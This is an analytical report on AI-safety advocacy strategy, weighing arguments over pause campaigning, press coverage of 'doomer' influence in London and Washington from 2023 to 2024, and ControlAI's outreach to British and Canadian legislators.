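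Fournes, who worked for years in quantitative finance, compares hesitant politicians to fund managers. A fund manager who loses money along with everyone else keeps his clients, but one who loses money alone goes out of business. Politicians face a similar risk when they take up a cause before their colleagues do, and a large, visible group of worried voters reduces that risk.

One objection is that such a movement will send representatives too many clumsy letters. Da Rui and Fournes answer that experts make the argument and the letters only need to show that voters care. They rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that politicians judge a movement by its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. PauseAI's email tool weakens this answer, because a message that takes less than a minute to send shows numbers but very little commitment. Leicht's point about recruited activists also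 applies, since PauseAI openly trains organisers to recruit more organisers.

Da Rui and Fournes concede that countries restrained human cloning without a mass movement. They think AI is different because companies and governments have much stronger reasons to keep developing it. That is plausible, but Bricmont's request supports only part of it. She asked for public support, which could come from opinion polls, churches or trade unions as well as a pause movement.

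Voters who dislike AI may want their representatives to address something other than extinction risk. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which AI had a worse net rating than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The article also reports that safety advocates have long worried that fears about jobs or surveillance would push extinction risk out of legislation. Alex McCoy, who works on a left-wing coalition at an advocacy group, suggested that these everyday fears could instead lead people to worry about extinction.

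PauseAI has tried something similar, with poor results. In the comments under Soares's essay, a person who had spent about a year there said the group got the organisers of a Facebook community of 80,000 artists to share its material, but nobody responded. Media campaigns about copyright did little better, and the commenter came to believe that everything PauseAI does should put extinction first. This is one person's account, and it dates from before the surge of interest in 2026. It still counts against Leicht's prediction that pause organisers will drift towards easier causes, since this organiser tried such causes and decided against them.

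### Radicals make moderates look reasonable

Many campaigners believe that demanding a halt makes smaller demands look sensible. If a pause becomes something politicians can discuss, compulsory safety tests start to look like the middle ground. Scholars of social movements call this a positive radical flank effect, and their research on other causes is the best test of it. Someone who believes in the effect can campaign for a pause while expecting to settle for less.

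Da Rui and Fournes draw on Bill Moyer, a strategist who wrote that lasting movements need people in four roles. Citizens treat the concern as normal, change agents organise them, reformers work inside institutions, and rebels force the issue onto the public agenda through defiance. Movements tend to stall when one role is missing or crowds out the rest.

PauseAI holds protests to show how many people care, and tries to make them look mainstream. It does not see itself as a rebel group. Da Rui and Fournes write that an organising group that people took for rebels would "forfeit its own credibility" and make it harder for ordinary citizens to speak up. The worst of the possible failures they list for their movement is an association with violence, which they call catastrophic unless the group publicly cuts ties at once.

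They therefore accept Leicht's basic claim that a bad reputation can spread from one group to its neighbours. But Leicht wants the policy institutes to keep their distance from any organised movement, while PauseAI wants a lawful movement to keep its distance from people who break laws or damage property. Leicht doubts that officials would distinguish the lawful movement from the lawbreakers, and whether they can is again a question of fact.

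### Hidden views come out later

The argument about candour concerns its effects over several years. Soares shares the worry, already voiced on LessWrong, that advocates who talk only about terrorists making biological weapons with AI will later have to explain why they left out extinction. He thinks the omission "spends down future credibility". It may also discourage an official who was starting to think about the larger danger. And it rarely keeps the advocates' real view secret, because many people in AI safety have written about extinction under their own names, where any aide can find it.

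Holly Elmore applies the demand for consistency to conduct as well as speech, rebuking colleagues who have ties to AI companies. One commenter on Soares's essay argued that parents denounce anyone they believe is threatening their children, so advocates who stay friendly with AI developers seem not to believe their own warnings. Another commenter replied that calling individuals evil ends conversations that might have changed their minds.

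The governance side can reasonably reply that many of its members are being candid when they hedge, because they do not hold the view they are accused of hiding. One participant in the same discussion, speaking for people who put the risk at around 25 per cent, said he could not honestly tell officials that AI development is ridiculous and should stop. He thought a movement to stop AI would make things worse in many possible futures. He compared it to Iranian leftists who said the Shah's regime should end. They were right in a sense, but too confident, because so much depended on how it ended.

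Others in policy work care about biological weapons for their own sake, so they deceive nobody by raising them. Soares doubts that this covers most cases. He bets that the same people would no longer put biological weapons first if the whole world already agreed that the race to superintelligence was suicidal. Another commenter said that people worried about AI often privately wish development would stop but tell outsiders that stopping is naive. The participant who had used the Iranian comparison admitted that he had sometimes made this mistake.

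Campaigners have faced questions about their own candour. A critic later accused ControlAI's campaign against deepfakes of exaggerating the harm, and ControlAI of caring about deepfakes mainly as a way to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign had misled anyone. ControlAI has since moved away from such short campaigns and concentrates on extinction and superintelligence.

Part of this disagreement is about values. Alfour believes that people in AI policy who fear extinction act wrongly if they don't make that fear abundantly clear, whatever effect it has on officials. His critics judge a message mainly by its results. If research proved that officials respond better to talk of biological weapons, it would seriously weaken Soares's claim that candour works, but Alfour would still have his moral objection.

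### How dangerous it is to involve the public

Some of the resistance to pause campaigning comes from a fear of what the public might do once it takes an interest. Katja Grace, a researcher who is known for surveys of AI experts and works outside the campaign groups, does not think that getting the public involved is very dangerous. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she writes that some of the people around her think of the public as a "wild and crazy god" that one could awaken, with very unpredictable results.

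Grace lists two other views that make this one easier to accept. She thinks it is far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping too much of it. Badly designed rules would very often just slow AI down by accident, which she considers a minor harm. She also thinks a world that halted AI would be unlikely to keep it halted for an extremely long time. She compares worrying about such a long halt to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again.

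If she is right, a clumsy public campaign can do only limited harm by going too far. Her argument does less to answer Leicht's worry that politicians will satisfy an angry public with a law about something else. Such a law might not slow AI development at all, and it would use up voters' attention.

Grace had argued earlier that societies have stopped or sharply curtailed other technologies, such as human gene editing and nuclear energy. The researcher Carl Shulman objected that governments and the public were not yet willing to support even modest safety measures, so campaigning for one as drastic as a pause seemed unwise. His objection has since weakened. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research polling suggesting that AI gained more importance for the public in one week of September 2026 than in the whole year before, and he reports that many lawmakers began calling for regulation.

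The campaigners also believe the public has a right to be involved. Da Rui and Fournes object that the companies are racing towards superintelligence without democratic consent, and on that view people are entitled to a say even if they use it badly. Leicht objects only to strategists who cultivate the public, while PauseAI sees recruiting and organising as an ordinary part of democracy.

An advocate who expects superintelligence within three years, like the official at Soares's dinner, has little use for a reputation that would take ten years to build. Someone who expects it much later has good reason to heed Clark's warning about raising a false alarm. But a short deadline is also a problem for PauseAI, which hopes to reach critical mass in two to three years and could expect governments to negotiate a treaty only after that.

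Da Rui and Fournes reply that movements do not grow steadily. A shocking event can bring in many new people and briefly make a demand achievable, if an organisation already exists to receive them. PauseAI's surge of recruits in September 2026 fits that description.

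## What the press stories of 2023 and 2024 blamed

Between September 2023 and March 2024, reporters in London and Washington published a series of articles about people who feared an AI apocalypse and were gaining influence in government. Many officials probably first encountered the "doomer" image in these articles, long before they saw a protest. If protesters are giving AI safety a bad name, as Leicht fears, the articles should mention them.

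Even earlier, in June 2023, *Nature* urged its readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A week later, a *Washington Post* piece on elite universities quoted critics who thought claims about existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research". Both pieces appeared a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that defends taking the risk seriously, cites them both.

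### Advisers in London and Washington

Politico ran the first long feature from London on 14 September 2023. In March, a British government policy paper had described existential risk only as "high impact, low probability". Less than six months later, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was mentioning it in speeches and had set up an AI taskforce and called an international summit. The reporter gave much of the credit for this shift to "AI Cassandras" from effective altruism (EA) and traced their grants and jobs. EA donors funded three of the taskforce's four newest partner organisations. A think tank that works on extreme risks was arranging to lend its head of AI policy to the science ministry for one day a week.

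Several critics in the article disliked the movement's closeness to AI companies. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, suspected that talk of future "frontier" models was a way to bring big technology firms into the discussion. Andrea Miotti, who worked at an AI safety company, spoke of a "real regulatory capture story", meaning that an industry was gaining control of its own rules. Luke Kemp, who studied existential risk at Cambridge, said people with such deep ties to the companies could not be objective regulators. Miotti and Kemp both worked on the same dangers as the people they criticised.

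The government denied that effective altruists were steering its policy. Michael Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said people in the movement had warned about AI before today's companies existed, and that many of its grantees wanted strong regulation over the industry's objections. Haydn Belfield, an effective altruist at Cambridge, doubted that the think tanks had become any better at lobbying after years of trying, and said he just thought "the world's gotten worse."

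In this article, the demand for a pause is one reason for the movement's success. The reporter wrote that the Future of Life Institute's open letter and the later extinction statement had helped feed a media frenzy, and that Sunak responded by promising to look carefully at the risks. One remark in the article does support Jack Clark's picture of the weary policymaker. Matt Clifford, who was preparing the summit for Sunak, had encouraged people at an EA conference in June to join the government, and told them that hyping apocalyptic risks did not usually work with policymakers.

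Politico's Brendan Bordelon followed on 13 October with *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He found that, through the Horizon Institute, Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had picked three senators to lead on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for AI companies, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

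Much of the article is about money. Open Philanthropy had given $15.5 million that spring to RAND, a large research institute that advises the American government, and $97 million since 2019 to a technology think tank at Georgetown University. It had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy's main donor had invested in Anthropic, and a member of Open Philanthropy's staff sat on Anthropic's board. Some of Bordelon's sources concluded that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. A congressional watchdog called the fellowships a conflict of interest.

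Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. Bordelon had found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document that said the programme would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophes, but that candidates need not hold any particular worldview. Levine argued that licences would burden the richest companies most. Dustin Moskovitz, the donor, promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

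Bordelon's sources objected to the message as well as the money. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, called the focus on speculative harms "almost like a caricature" of the present situation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Biden White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, called it "speculative science fiction". The people they had in mind were congressional aides and think-tank researchers who believed in these harms, and nobody in the article marches or asks for a pause.

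Within days, *Fortune*'s AI newsletter relayed the story under the headline *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), by a Politico colleague, described Bordelon's work over those months as "following the money". Bordelon also covered industry money, reporting in December that Google and Microsoft were helping to fund congressional staff who worked on AI. Later that month he reported that RAND had played a key part in drafting President Biden's executive order. RAND's spokesman answered that the institute exists to do research and share it, according to DailyAI's summary of that story, *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023).

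Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, published at the end of December, comes closest to Leicht's charge. It described a culture clash between effective altruists and the rest of Washington, with details about group houses and polyamory. A biosecurity researcher called the movement a "cult" and claimed to recognise its members because they go by three initials. The article introduces Yudkowsky near the top as someone who would accept a nuclear war to stop AI. It says most effective altruists are less militant, but it lists a "pause" on giant AI experiments among the policies they and their allies wanted, along with reporting rules and licences.

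Robin Hanson, an economist who had left the movement, told Politico he had heard rumours that its advocates were "having trouble getting through". He said they ignored the custom of making modest, concrete requests and were "asking for huge things". An anonymous researcher said that "scary hyperbole" could impress a policymaker for two meetings, but the effect would fade unless the visitor suggested something practical to do. Roel Dobbe, a systems safety researcher at Delft, no longer wanted to describe his work as "AI safety" because the phrase had become "tainted".

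Hanson's explanation is the one that most supports critics of pause campaigning, because it blames the size of the demand. But he was passing on rumours, and the people making the huge requests were governance professionals. Dobbe's remark shows that the bad image had spread to a neighbouring field. He blamed the effective altruists' takeover of the subject, which he thought billionaires' money had sped up. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that people had also called its work on pandemics speculative before COVID. He acknowledged "genuine and important expert disagreement" about AI and asked critics to weigh the arguments.

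In February 2024 Bordelon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that the Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Policy had each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in three months. Critics called the lobbying a "well-funded smokescreen" against regulation and competition. The blogger technoskeptic found that absurd, and estimated in *Once You See the Big Tech Bias* that supporters of fast AI development were outspending the sceptics by at least 200 to one. Politico itself later reported, in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, that IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Andreessen's firm a16z and the billionaire Charles Koch had joined a loose campaign against the safety groups.

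### The Bletchley summit

Reporters covering Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 wrote mostly about which AI risks should take priority. Bloomberg's *AI doomers take center stage at the UK's AI Summit* describes technology leaders and academics arguing over whether discrimination and misinformation should take precedence over the end of civilisation. Some openly feared that doomers would dominate the meeting, and news about Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter, made them more anxious.

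Critics outside the summit complained about who had been invited. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, helped coordinate a letter in which more than 100 organisations called the event "a missed opportunity". They told Sunak that the summit marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, while a few corporations tried to shape the rules. Civil society groups that attended signed a statement asking governments to act on well-established harms. The AI Now Institute published it as *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*. The organisers had said in advance that they did not mean to play down bias or misinformation, and that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with them.

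On the right, Kuszynski (2023) called the attention to extinction "a waste of time" and blamed Silicon Valley for it in *The AI Safety Summit was undermined by sci-fi catastrophism*. The label "doomer" was not always contemptuous. Ciaran Martin used it in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* and still thought the summit had "moved the world forward on AI safety".

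Comparable articles from Brussels are hard to find, which is only weak evidence that nobody wrote any. The closest is *AI Safety Summit*, a complaint from the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch. *AI Safety Summit* criticised journalists for repeating the summit's emphasis on frontier risks, and warned that some of the organisations behind that emphasis got money and influence from their ties to powerful technology firms. Like Politico, it targeted corporate money, noting that technology companies had spent €113 million in a year on lobbying the EU, while one of the main philanthropic funds for European civil society groups had about €2 million a year.

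### How often protest comes up

The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* (March 2024) begins with "new age ideologues" who expect AI to become conscious and wipe out humanity. The article responds to a report, paid for by the State Department, that likened the danger of AI to that of nuclear weapons and suggested jail for unauthorised development. The writer links one of the report's co-authors, Edouard Harris, to effective altruism through his posts on LessWrong and earlier work with Yudkowsky's institute, although Harris said he was not an effective altruist. The article also covers RAND's grants and a Senate forum at which Schumer asked his guests for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity.

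The left-wing magazine Jacobin had attacked the same circle a month earlier for a different reason. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accused EA think tanks of using their easy access to the White House to push a hawkish policy towards China.

| Story | Main subject | Reply from the accused | Where the blame falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico from London, September 2023 | EA links of Sunak's taskforce and advisers | The government denied EA influence; the funder said its grantees opposed industry | Insider access, company ties, belief in extinction |
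| *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, October 2023 | Donor-paid fellows in Congress and agencies | No policy goals and no screening for beliefs | Funded staff, company ties, belief in extinction |
| Coverage of Bletchley, November 2023 | A quarrel over present and future harms | Other bodies would deal with present harms | Corporate access, belief in extinction |
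| Politico on RAND, December 2023 | RAND's part in Biden's order | RAND does research and shares it | Donors' money, insider access |
| *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, December 2023 | A culture clash in Washington | Experts disagree, so weigh the arguments | Money, belief in extinction, huge demands |
| The Daily Beast, March 2024 | EA influence on American AI policy | Harris said he was not an effective altruist | EA insiders in government, donors' money, belief in extinction |

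Money or privileged access to government comes up in every row, and belief in extinction in all but one, but none mentions street protest. Politico's London feature, its two long Washington features and the Daily Beast article do not mention a march, a blockade or PauseAI. The idea of halting AI comes up a few times, through the Future of Life Institute's letter, the December list of policies and Yudkowsky's TIME article, all written for publication by well-connected people.

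The "doomer" image therefore took hold in the press without help from street activists. This doesn't show that a larger movement would do no damage. Pause protests were so small in 2023 that reporters had almost nothing to write about, so the lack of coverage is poor evidence of what officials thought of the larger marches of 2026.

Leicht could also argue that public alarm made the advisers newsworthy. Politico's London reporter believed something like this, since in that account the open letters came first and the government's interest followed. Yudkowsky's article then became a stock detail in stories about people who had never endorsed it, so the press can link moderates to a maximal demand. But Bordelon would have had a story about any policy institute whose donors also fund AI companies, whatever Yudkowsky had written.

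### RAND, NIST and Congress

Members of Congress soon raised the suspicion in these articles with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that Biden had asked to set up an AI Safety Institute. On 14 December 2023 six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director about its planned research grants. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Valerie Foushee's office, lists them. They objected that NIST had announced no competition for the money. They also wrote that outside groups working on AI safety often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims".

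The lawmakers did not say which groups would get the grants, but two anonymous sources told Politico that RAND was one of them (*Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*). A footnote in the letter cites a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as a worrying example of research that was not peer reviewed. One of the sources, who worked on AI policy at a large technology company, said the Science Committee cared about measurement and that people who study existential risk had no benchmarks. NIST replied that it had made no decisions and was considering ways to hold a competition.

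This letter is the firmest evidence from the period that officials distrusted AI safety research. Members of both parties signed it, and they were criticising the kind of institute that is supposed to protect the field's reputation. At an October hearing, Foushee, the senior Democrat on one of the subcommittees, had already dismissed existential risks as "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction". The letter's complaint was narrower and easier to answer, since RAND could have dealt with much of it by publishing its methods and sending its reports to reviewers.

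Evidence for a second episode at NIST is much thinner. In March 2024 VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that employees were threatening to resign after learning that Paul Christiano was about to get a senior post at the new institute. Christiano had pioneered a standard method of training AI models on human feedback, and had put the chance of AI ending in "doom" at about 50 per cent. According to VentureBeat, staff feared his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called him "extremely qualified" for some of the work in Biden's order, but said he understood why scientists used to careful measurement were nervous about testing for hypothetical risks.

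VentureBeat relied on "at least two sources", whom it did not name, for its report of a staff revolt over Christiano's beliefs and associations, and it did not say how many people were threatening to leave. Readers discussing the story on an EA forum, under *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment*, pointed out that the number could be as low as two and that the sources might not work at NIST. One of them still thought the report more likely right than wrong. Within about a week, the Daily Beast called it a "mutiny". Christiano still got the job, and when NIST (2024) announced the institute's new leaders on 16 April, its director said she was "very pleased to welcome" them.

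Republicans also used Bordelon's reporting. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND demanding records of its work on Biden's order. His footnotes cited several Politico stories. He accused RAND of serving large AI companies and of helping the administration censor social media. He described Open Philanthropy as "the charitable arm of these AI companies", though Moskovitz's Facebook fortune pays for most of its work. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, made similar accusations about AI companies in 2025.

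Conservative journalists continued to cover the story. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* revived Cruz's complaints but cautioned that an official's ties to a think tank do not prove that its donors dictated his opinions. Another Examiner article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, added that a second Moskovitz charity had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

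By then the same network faced criticisms that could not all be true. Bordelon's sources thought it protected technology companies, Jacobin thought it was provoking China, and Cruz thought it was censoring conservatives. All three drew on the same grants and job titles, which anyone could look up. A policy group can soften its tone more easily than it can hide its funding.

### Whether secrecy made the image

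Some people in the field think AI safety damaged its own credibility by working out of public view. Transformer's April 2026 article on why the movement "needs normies" argued that AI safety had deliberately excluded the public because its leading figures feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. The fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's bestselling book on the danger, *Superintelligence*, had partly inspired the founding of OpenAI. But the article said that excluding the public led to distrust from every side. A former Biden official had told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as left-wing, while in Washington "on the left they think EAs are the devil". Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, said that everyone else mostly asks, "Who are you guys?"

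The press stories fit this diagnosis well. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a network of policy groups a plan for licensing AI and said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients to keep it "off the public internet". RAND explained that the draft was not final. When Bordelon published the email, it looked like a secret campaign, though the proposal was a conventional one that OpenAI's chief executive was publicly urging Congress to adopt. "It's all kind of hidden," Venkatasubramanian said of the network. A former board chairman of the congressional ethics office asked for full disclosure of who was paying the fellows.

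But the former official is one anonymous person talking about effective altruists, and gave no reason for the left's dislike. Even if a think tank had published every grant and draft, that openness would not have persuaded Raji and Foushee, because they thought the fear of extinction was itself misplaced.

Transformer also drew on *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews from 2024 in which 17 experts discussed the field's mistakes. Nine thought the field relied too much on abstract theory, and eight thought it was too insular. Four said that some advocates pushed views that were too extreme or strange. The examples included Yudkowsky's certainty of disaster and PauseAI, which risked putting people off if it focused more on protest. Three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake, and one supported a pause. David Krueger, a Cambridge professor, complained by contrast that colleagues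 were too frightened to say plainly that AI might take over.

Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, gave the explanation that best fits Bordelon's articles. He said the field was too intent on gaining power through fundraising, government jobs and influence inside companies. An outsider cannot easily tell whether people doing this want to prevent a catastrophe or simply want power, since both motives lead to the same behaviour. Ngo wanted the field to earn legitimacy by explaining the risks openly and doing its work well.

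We cannot tell from these interviews how much harm any of the mistakes did. *Big Picture AI Safety* says in its summary that there was "no consensus". The interviewer did not put every topic to every expert, so "eight of 17" means that at least eight held the view, and the other nine did not necessarily disagree. One reader who commented on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* had the strong impression that the 17 were less independent of Open Philanthropy than some other researchers. All 17 also work in the field, so they were judging its public image as insiders.

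One reader who commented on the interviews clearly expressed the fear that Leicht describes. Under *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, the reader wrote of cringing at PauseAI's protests because the public would associate a group the reader belonged to with the actions of a few people. A PauseAI member asked what was so embarrassing, since the protesters had only worn shirts, handed out leaflets, held signs, given speeches and chanted. The reader apologised for being harsh. Another commenter thought protests could even build credibility if the people in the photographs smiled and looked reasonable. Nobody in the exchange cited an official who had seen a protest.

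Leicht rejects Transformer's proposed remedy, a broader popular movement. He thinks the field's best assets are expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. He conceded to the magazine that there is a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else, and said he had no solution to it. After Bordelon's articles and the House letter, expert credibility was already weaker than he suggests, at least in Congress.

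### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

Many of the critics in these articles also charged that fear of extinction distracts governments from the damage AI already does. This charge matters for credibility because it turned researchers and politicians who wanted AI regulation against other supporters of it. Representative Ted Lieu told Politico that groups with technology money lobbied him about existential threats, while very few people asked him to regulate biased facial recognition.

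Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on the public. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its immediate harms, others read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The first experiment asked how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, the second asked how likely and how serious those outcomes were, and the third asked all three questions.

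The catastrophic headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which people in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, readers of the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The drop did not appear in the third experiment, which was the largest.

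Hoes and Gilardi's participants read five headlines, which is very different from sitting on a Senate committee. Venkatasubramanian worried that Congress would pay attention to AI only once, so advocates had "one shot". A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to official agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

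Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the safety camp, had looked for signs of that kind of distraction at the end of 2023. He examined five sorts of evidence and called each weak on its own. Google searches for most present harms and for the researchers who study them held steady or rose after the alarm of that spring. In his statistical model, more interest in existential risk went with slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Researchers who study present harms gained Twitter followers faster than before, and their organisations kept winning grants, including $1.33 million from the Ford Foundation for the Algorithmic Justice League in August 2023. He also compared AI with environmentalism, where few people complain that climate campaigners distract from habitat loss or overfishing,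 but he doubted that the comparison showed much about AI.

A later philosophical review, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), relies partly on Grunewald's work and judges the distraction claim "largely unsupported". Grunewald's remaining evidence, on policy, is the most relevant to what Bordelon's critics feared. RAND staff helped draft Biden's executive order, but it still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The Bletchley summit looked more like what the critics had predicted. Three of its four discussions of risk covered extinction-related subjects, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness.

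## How officials in London, Brussels and Washington reacted to talk of extinction

Journalists mostly blamed donors and insiders for the doomer image, but the first claim against pause activism is that officials turn away from people who warn of extinction. Speeches, parliamentary records and campaigners' own counts of their meetings can only partly test this claim, because an official who thinks a visitor is a crank will rarely say so in public.

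### Sunak's government

In March 2023, a white paper from Rishi Sunak's government called existential risk from AI improbable. On 24 May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. In a speech on 26 October, he quoted the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement and said that in extreme and very unlikely cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He also told people not to lose sleep over it and said Britain would not rush to regulate.

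The Bletchley summit opened six days later. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but did not use the word "extinction".

A head of government had therefore heard the warning in its starkest form and repeated it. This is only limited encouragement for campaigners, because he heard it from company chiefs and, according to Politico, well-placed advisers. Sunak also accepted the warning without pursuing the pause that activists wanted, and set up an institute to test models. Officials can believe in the danger and still rule out a halt, so their refusal to support a ban is poor evidence that talk of extinction put them off.

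### ControlAI's figures

ControlAI's campaign is a better test, because its staff approached legislators from outside and began with no contacts. From December 2024, about three full-time advisers wrote to British parliamentarians, briefed those who agreed to meet, and asked them for public support. lgonza counted 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, up from 112 in February, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Ninety-three of the 125 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the other 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Fortune (2026) still reported "more than 125" on 30 July.

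These are essentially the campaign's own numbers. lgonza belongs to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and ControlAI's staff could comment on the assessment before it came out. lgonza disclosed both facts.

Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when their meeting began, 48.5 per cent signed. Dividing February's 112 supporters by the 150 or so legislators briefed by then gives a higher rate, about three in four, because it counts supporters who signed by email or before their meeting. If all of the roughly 160 meetings held by May had been with politicians who were not yet supporters, about 78 would have signed as a result, and the other 47 supporters would have come by another route.

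| Measure | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters as a share of people briefed, February 2026 | 112 ÷ more than 150 | Under 75% |
| Share who signed after a meeting, May 2026 | ControlAI's own rate | 48.5% |
| Westminster supporters as a share of both Houses, May 2026 | 93 ÷ about 1,450 | About 6% |
| MPs who support the campaign as a share of the Commons, May 2026 | About 46 ÷ 650 | About 7% |

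lgonza puts ControlAI's reach at about 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians. That figure appears to divide all 125 supporters, including the 32 from the devolved legislatures, by the membership of Westminster alone.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is milder than the campaign's reputation suggests. It mentions extinction only in reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk a global priority. It then praises specialised AI, says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls on Britain to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. It does not call for a pause or a ban, and a Labour MP who signs it is asking the government to keep a promise from Labour's own manifesto. The supporters listed include Viscount Camrose, a former Conservative minister for AI, so signing evidently does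 not look disreputable, and politicians risk very little by doing it.

Selection bias is a bigger problem with these figures. The meetings reached fewer than one in ten of Britain's legislators, who number about 1,700 counting the devolved bodies. Members who found the invitation absurd could delete it and would not be counted.

If talk of extinction does the damage that Anton Leicht and other critics fear, most of it would be among people who never replied to ControlAI's invitations. Suppose ControlAI had invited 1,000 people, 160 came and 78 of those signed. Then 49 per cent of those who came would have signed, but only 8 per cent of those invited. Many of the 840 who stayed away would have been busy or uninterested, and some might have decided that people who worry about AI are cranks. The meeting figures would be the same whether 10 people or 500 had decided that.

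ControlAI's work in Canada reached a larger share of legislators. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (2026), Ishual, who runs that work, reports briefing more than 135 of about 428 members of the Canadian Parliament, nearly a third, since July 2025. More than 40 parliamentarians, about 30 per cent of those briefed, publicly support the Canadian statement. A lower rate would be expected if wider outreach reaches less sympathetic people. But the two countries are hard to compare, since the Canadian statement became public only in June and the campaign there seeks to prohibit superintelligence, which is harder to endorse.

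The British record cannot show how many politicians thought less of the field after hearing about extinction. To find out, someone would have to randomly assign similar offices to receive an invitation that mentions either extinction or cyberattacks, then compare the replies.

### Whether the support changes policy

When Gabriel Alfour presented the February figures on LessWrong, a critic doubted that they mattered. The critic counted 35 MPs among the 112 supporters and noted that this was about 5 per cent of the Commons, and that 33 MPs had signed a motion on the dangers of AI chatbots that same month. The critic suggested that a few dozen MPs might simply dislike AI and readily sign statements against it. The critic also thought two debates in the Lords meant little, since peers discuss five to ten subjects every working day. Alfour replied that he had meant only to refute the experts who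 said politicians would not listen to talk of extinction.

Another reader asked whether ten times the staff could win over 350 MPs, a majority. That assumes the next 300 MPs would be as easy to persuade as the first 35, which is unlikely because the first 35 were self-selected.

Since February, ControlAI's supporters have taken greater political risks. In March, 11 MPs from three parties sponsored an amendment, written with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI drafted the bill and that bills of this kind very rarely become law. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and seek an international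 agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

Seventy names are about 5 per cent of the members of the two Houses. That is three-quarters of the number at Westminster who support the milder statement, although the two lists may contain different people. The amendment came months before the alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and Sobel introduced his bill on the day Coxon announced his resignation. ControlAI had therefore found legislators willing to back strong measures before the public took much notice.

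Of the five MPs the LessWrong critic sampled, only Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru had spoken about superintelligence. He was due to lead the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber on 19 November, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). The critic was right that Lake was unusual, but one committed MP was enough to get a debate scheduled.

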